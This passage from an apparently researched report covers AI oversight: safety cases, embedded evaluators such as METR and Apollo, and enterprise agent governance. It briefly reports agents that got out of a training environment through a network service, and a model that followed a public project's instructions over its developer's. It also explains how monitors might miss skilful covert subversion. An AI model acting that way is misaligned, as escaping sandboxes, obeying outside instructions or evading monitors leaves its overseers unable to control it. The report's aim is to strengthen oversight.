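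For a training run, a central claim might be that the model has no route to the internet. A test showing that web pages don't load would be weak evidence for this. A good reviewer would list every service that crosses the boundary, however mundane, and try to send a message through each. The list would include DNS and the service that the agents exploited in July.

Reviewers should also look for claims that depend on one another. At OpenAI, the safety lab Apollo Research is assessing four claims about subversion, which here means a model working covertly against its developer. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during staff use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The evidence for the third claim depends on the fourth, because any attempt the monitors missed would not appear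 in the record.

Suppose monitors flag nothing in 10,000 sessions of staff use. If they catch 90% of attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about three attempts per 10,000 sessions, at 95% confidence. But if the developer measured that 90% on clumsy planted attempts, and the monitors catch only 10% of skilful ones, the rate could be as high as 30 per 10,000. The reviewer should therefore examine how the developer planted the attempts before giving much weight to the clean record.

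A safety case can also fail because it leaves out a risk. The model that posted to GitHub was following the public project's instructions over OpenAI's, which may not have been subversion. A model could do harm by obeying the wrong instructions even if all four of Apollo's claims held.

### Outsiders with a desk inside

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and evaluators cannot check those procedures by querying the finished model.

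In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving such access to the nonprofit METR (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis.

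A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced narrower agreements with four organisations. They are METR, Apollo, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many of the terms.

| Assessor | Question | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
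| METR at Anthropic | How risky are the models, and how far does AI speed up Anthropic's research? | Close to that of Anthropic's risk team | Its own conclusions; Anthropic may redact non-public information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Could models covertly subvert oversight, and would anyone notice? | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
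| METR at OpenAI | Did the model misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Saved versions of the model and records from that run | Its own findings, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How good are OpenAI's alignment tests? | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | One report, on released models only, with possible redactions |
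| Goodfire at OpenAI | What do a model's internals reveal during training? | Model internals, through its own platform | Lessons as the work proceeds, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

All these groups have relevant expertise, but some are more independent than others. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the models for its analysis. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and workspace, but OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part. Goodfire has a weaker claim to independence because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

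Every arrangement is weak on standing, the third condition of effective challenge. None of the published terms lets an assessor stop a training run. METR has the widest view at Anthropic, but OpenAI has agreed to more useful reporting than a private report to management. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the board's safety committee will receive the findings without redactions. Transluce may also take disputes to that committee and publish which requests for access OpenAI refused.

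Limits on assessors' access to staff may matter as much as limits on their access to data. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, notes that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem able to interview employees. If someone not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an engineer with doubts about a safeguard might reasonably keep quiet. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

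By 4 December, the pilot's scope was already in dispute. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Nightingale researchers warned Apollo might reach no definitive finding. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had treated Apollo's right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the agreement. Apollo's complaint suggests that this right is useful even if it doesn't widen access.

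### What METR's first reports achieved

METR's work at Anthropic is an early test of how much an embedded assessor can do. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, which spent 11 weeks there and held about 15 interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

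*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report described AI's effect on the company's research speed differently. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and conceded that exceeding two was plausible. An outsider could not have noticed the difference in tone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

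METR publicly contradicted Anthropic on an important point, but readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. This reason is plausible, since details of how a lab speeds up its research would be valuable to rivals. But the redactions also prevent other experts from checking whether METR read the evidence correctly.

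### The White House accord

Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Anthropic says it includes a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators".

It is too soon to judge compliance because the assessments at OpenAI have barely begun. OpenAI presents its four agreements as fulfilling the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible, although they fall short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Anthropic can cite its arrangement with METR. It is less clear whether these arrangements amount to an audit. An evaluator tests what a model does, while an auditor checks whether the company follows its own controls, such as whether staff pause a run after 30 minutes of doubt. If model tests alone satisfy the pledge, most of those controls will go unexamined.

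### Seeing without being able to stop

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter under that name, argues against relying on invited assessors such as METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). METR has too few people, its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison makes the evaluators' position look stronger than it is, because a bank cannot remove its supervisor.

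## How far have enterprises put this into practice?

Companies that only use AI agents have no equivalent of METR's team at Anthropic. Most evidence about how they oversee their agents comes from surveys and the companies' own accounts.

Adoption figures are a poor guide to governance, because a company can deploy agents without overseeing them well. ITPro reports that 40% of large enterprises in a 2026 McKinsey survey were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Two other surveys covered governance.

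### Policies are more common than monitoring

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) scores organisations on a four-level scale for five aspects of responsible AI, including the governance of agents. In Britain, the Bank of England and the FCA surveyed financial firms and published the results on 26 October as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The survey was voluntary, as Berchem notes in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026). The British figures here come from DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

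| | McKinsey | Bank of England and FCA |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | About 500 organisations across industries and regions | 196 financial firms, of which 105 completed the full version with detailed questions on agents |
| When | December 2025 to January 2026 | July 2026 |
| What it measured | A score on McKinsey's own scale | Which agents and controls a firm reported having |
| Result on governance | About 30% reached level three or higher for agents | 94% had firm-wide AI policies; about half reported ongoing monitoring |
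| Who gains from the answer | McKinsey, which sells advice to companies with low scores | Firms that look careful to their own regulators |

The British result is easier to interpret because "ongoing monitoring" is clearer to an outsider than "level three". Policies are probably more common than monitoring because a few people can write a policy in a month, while monitoring takes someone's time every day. Similarly, only about half of the firms reported periodic reviews of their systems. These answers concern AI in general, so the share of firms that monitor their agents could be higher or lower.

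The FCA has also collected examples of good and poor practice from its own supervision in *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October. *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026), an article based on a media alert, summarises the findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring.

McKinsey found that organisations with a clear owner for responsible AI scored 2.6 on average, compared with 1.8 for those without one. The comparison may be partly circular, since McKinsey's score includes governance.

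British firms mostly limit what their agents can do on their own. Of the 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents, but only 46% had agents that could carry out actions within predefined rules, and 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive work such as initiating payments, so the manufacturer's invoice agent would be unusual among them.

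By contrast, CIO Dive cites a June report from the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. Both results could be right, because an agent that acts within fixed rules has some autonomy but not "broad autonomy". Firms may also misjudge how much autonomy their agents have. A bank could truthfully report that its coding agent needs approval for certain actions even though many of its engineers have set rules that let it run almost anything.

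Non-response also makes the share of firms with agents uncertain. About 84 of the 105 firms that finished the full survey had agents. Among all 196 firms, the share could be from 43%, if none of the 91 that did not finish had agents, to 89%, if all of them did. The regulators present the results as evidence about the firms that took part.

### Singapore's handbook

Project MindForge, which MAS has led since 2023, provides the most detailed account of implementation in one industry. Its members wrote the handbook that MAS published in March. *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* (Yeo, 2026) describes the full set of documents: a 26-page handbook for executives, a 173-page handbook on operations, and 23 pages of case studies from DBS, Julius Baer, Prudential and an unnamed investment firm.

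The operations handbook has four sections, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026). They cover who oversees AI; how to find, rate and list each use of it; which controls to apply over its life; and what skills and systems this work requires. The sections follow the draft of the guidelines that MAS has since issued, so a bank that worked through the handbook in the spring had already begun preparing for them. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Project MindForge* lists Accenture, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft as partners, and these contributors were not neutral because all four sell AI or advice about it.

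DBS, a Singapore bank, relies heavily on committees to oversee AI. One of its executives told The Edge Singapore that the Responsible Data Use Committee assesses every use of AI before it goes live. The bank's operations division has its own committee for this, according to WatersTechnology's *Asia Awards 2025*. According to DBS's *Responsible and Ethical AI in Banking and Finance*, a cross-department taskforce evaluates pilots, and generative AI needs clearance at a more senior level than other AI does.

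DBS asks whether each use is purposeful, unsurprising, respectful and explainable. These are sensible questions about customers' data, but the answers would reveal little about the invoice agent. Paying suppliers is purposeful and unsurprising even if the agent gets one payment in 100 wrong. A committee therefore needs test results from someone independent of the developers. Yeo's summary of the DBS case doesn't mention independent testers, although a bank of that size almost certainly has some.

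DBS tracks all its AI models in a central repository. This differs from an agent register, because several agents with different permissions can run on one model.

An executive quoted by DBS says the bank has refined some uses of AI before expanding them, "particularly in areas involving customer personalisation". This is modest evidence that the reviews have some effect, though a count of the uses DBS changed or refused would be stronger evidence.

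The asset manager BlackRock, another member, instead added AI risks to its existing controls for information security, vendors and models, one of its executives told QA Financial. This costs less than setting up new committees, and staff already know the procedures. But a vendor questionnaire written for ordinary software may not cover whether the product can change its behaviour after the sale.

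### Where a firm with few agents could start

Linklaters says the executive handbook can be used at any level of experience with AI, but a firm with three agents and 12 employees won't set up a taskforce. It could instead introduce the main controls in the order below. The times are rough guesses.

| Step | Working days | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|---|
| List the agents and give each an owner | 1 | Nobody can limit or stop an agent they don't know about |
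| Remove unneeded permissions and set caps | 2 | Limits work even when nobody is watching |
| Set up logs and rehearse a halt | 2 | Someone can now notice a fault and end it |
| Have an outsider test the riskiest agent | 5 | The result shows whether the caps are too loose |
| Plant errors among the cases people review | 1 | The owner learns how much the reviews catch |
| Write the policy | 1 | It can describe what the firm really does |

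The whole list takes about 12 days, and the firm gets most of the protection against large losses in the first five days. If an agent already has the password to the firm's bank account, the owner should deal with that before listing anything.

Judging by the British survey, many large firms seem to have written a policy before setting up monitoring. They have a reason to start there, because 40 teams that each invent their own controls will produce incompatible logs. But the policy has to be followed by monitoring, and about half of those firms apparently don't have it yet.

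### What changes with 300 agents

Suppose the manufacturer grows to 300 agents. If each one changes ten times a month and the validator must review two of those changes, as with the invoice agent, there would be 600 reviews a month. At one day per review and 20 working days a month, the company would need 30 validators. At 100,000 euros each, they would cost 3 million euros a year.

Sorting the agents by risk makes this affordable:

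| Tier | Agents | Reviews by a validator | Days a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 15 | Two a month for each agent | 30 |
| Medium risk | 60 | One a quarter for each agent | 20 |
| Low risk | 225 | A sample of ten agents a month | 10 |

Three validators could do this work for 300,000 euros a year, though they would need help when many new agents arrived at once. The saving depends on assigning agents to the right tiers. If the company had wrongly placed five dangerous agents in the lowest tier, sampling ten different agents a month would cover only about half of them in a year. Software can help by checking permissions every night and moving any agent that gains access to payments or customer data into a higher tier.

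Even three validators may be hard to find because they need to understand both AI agents and the work the agents do. In McKinsey's survey, nearly 60% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as the main barrier to responsible AI, up from about 50% the year before. The manufacturer could train an experienced accounts clerk to design tests, and hire engineers to run them.

Faults that are rare in a single agent also become routine when a company runs many agents. If each agent has a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given month, 300 agents will average three such faults a month. An engineer can handle incidents for one agent alongside another job, but 300 agents need a rota of engineers.

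### Agents that nobody registered

A large company will also have agents that are missing from its register. Refusing credentials to unregistered agents helps, but an employee can still run one under their own login.

The company can estimate how many agents it has missed with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose a search of expense claims finds 40 unregistered agents and a search of network logs finds 60, with 20 on both lists. The expense search found a third of the agents in the network logs, so its 40 are probably about a third of the total, which would be 120. The two searches together found 80, which leaves about 40 undiscovered. The true number may be higher, because both searches would miss a free tool on someone's own laptop.

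Other agents arrive inside software the company has already bought. According to Fintech News Singapore, the MindForge handbook counts this as a form of shadow AI, meaning AI used without proper oversight. A vendor can add an AI feature in a routine update, and the contract doesn't oblige it to tell anyone. British firms are especially exposed because outside suppliers provide 39% of their AI systems, but 53% of those they consider highly material.

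The handbook suggests starting by asking every vendor whether its product contains AI or connects to it. The institution then sends each vendor a standard form, the AI Card, which covers the model's purpose and limits, how it can be monitored and how it was trained. Vendors tend to refuse to answer questions about training data, and most institutions have no documented process for deciding what to do when that happens. Institutions need a rule for these refusals and a contract clause that requires the vendor to announce significant changes.

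The handbook describes some partial substitutes for answers a vendor won't give. The vendor can promise to cover the cost of intellectual property claims, but that would not help if an agent paid the wrong supplier. The buyer can test the product itself, but an update may make the results out of date. If the vendor agrees, an outside auditor can check what the vendor won't show its customers.

Fintech News Singapore expects most vendors to accept the notice clause on request, but that may be optimistic for the largest ones. The three biggest providers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that British firms reported, so a small customer has little bargaining power.

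### Do strict rules drive staff to unapproved tools?

Critics of heavy governance argue that it creates shadow AI, the use of AI tools without approval. Employees do have an incentive to avoid a slow review. If an agent would save an employee two hours a week, she loses 12 hours during a six-week review, but she can sign up for a similar tool online in five minutes. Supporters of governance reply that a fast route for low-risk uses removes most of the temptation. With a one-day review, the same employee would lose less than half an hour.

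There is little direct evidence for either claim. German officials interviewed by Schmitz and colleagues described teams that cut back their plans before showing them to compliance units. This suggests that strict reviews change behaviour, but not that they lead people to use forbidden tools. Faster approval would also not address AI that arrives in a vendor's update.

DBS offers some support for the reply. An award summary by the research firm Celent reports that the bank passed more than 20 generative AI uses through its risk framework while cutting the time such projects took to deliver value from an average of 18 months to two or three. But DBS's *Responsible AI in banking* credits a shared data platform and a repository of reusable AI components for a similar reduction, from 15 months to just under three. The framework may therefore have sped up the projects or simply not slowed them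 down. Either way, a bank can apparently review its AI without adding a year to each project. These figures don't show whether DBS staff now use fewer unapproved tools, and two months is still a long wait for help with a small task such as a spreadsheet.

The manufacturer could test the reply by offering a one-day route in half its departments for agents that only read non-confidential data, then comparing how many unregistered agents it finds in each half after three months. Because staff would rate their own agents' risk, someone would have to check a sample, as with the lowest tier.

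### Which companies tell their story

Dayos, MSD and OCBC submitted their own case studies to IMDA, and DBS's appear in award write-ups and on its website. Companies with good results have more reason to publicise them. Suppose 100 companies adopt these arrangements, which work well in half of them. If one in five of the successful companies publishes a case study, but only one in 50 of the others does, readers will see ten successes and one failure. The success rate among published cases is therefore almost no guide to the rate among all adopters.

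Failures tend to become public through a regulator's order, as at Knight Capital, or an angry founder's post, as at PocketOS. Dramatic losses are more likely to be reported in these ways. A company whose validators cost more than the errors they prevent is unlikely to publish that, and nobody outside would notice.

Companies also rarely report losses they avoided, partly because they can't observe them. When DBS changed a use of AI before expanding it, the original version never ran, so the bank can only guess what it would have cost.

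Incident counts are not enough to show how far enterprises have put governance into practice. About 8% of organisations in McKinsey's survey, or roughly 40 of the 500, reported an AI incident. Almost 60% of those affected rated their organisation's response as satisfactory or worse, and McKinsey concludes from this that confidence in incident response has fallen. But that is only about 24 organisations, and some of them were satisfied. A low count can also mean that incidents went unnoticed, so a company that starts to monitor its agents may well report more incidents in its first year than one that doesn't.
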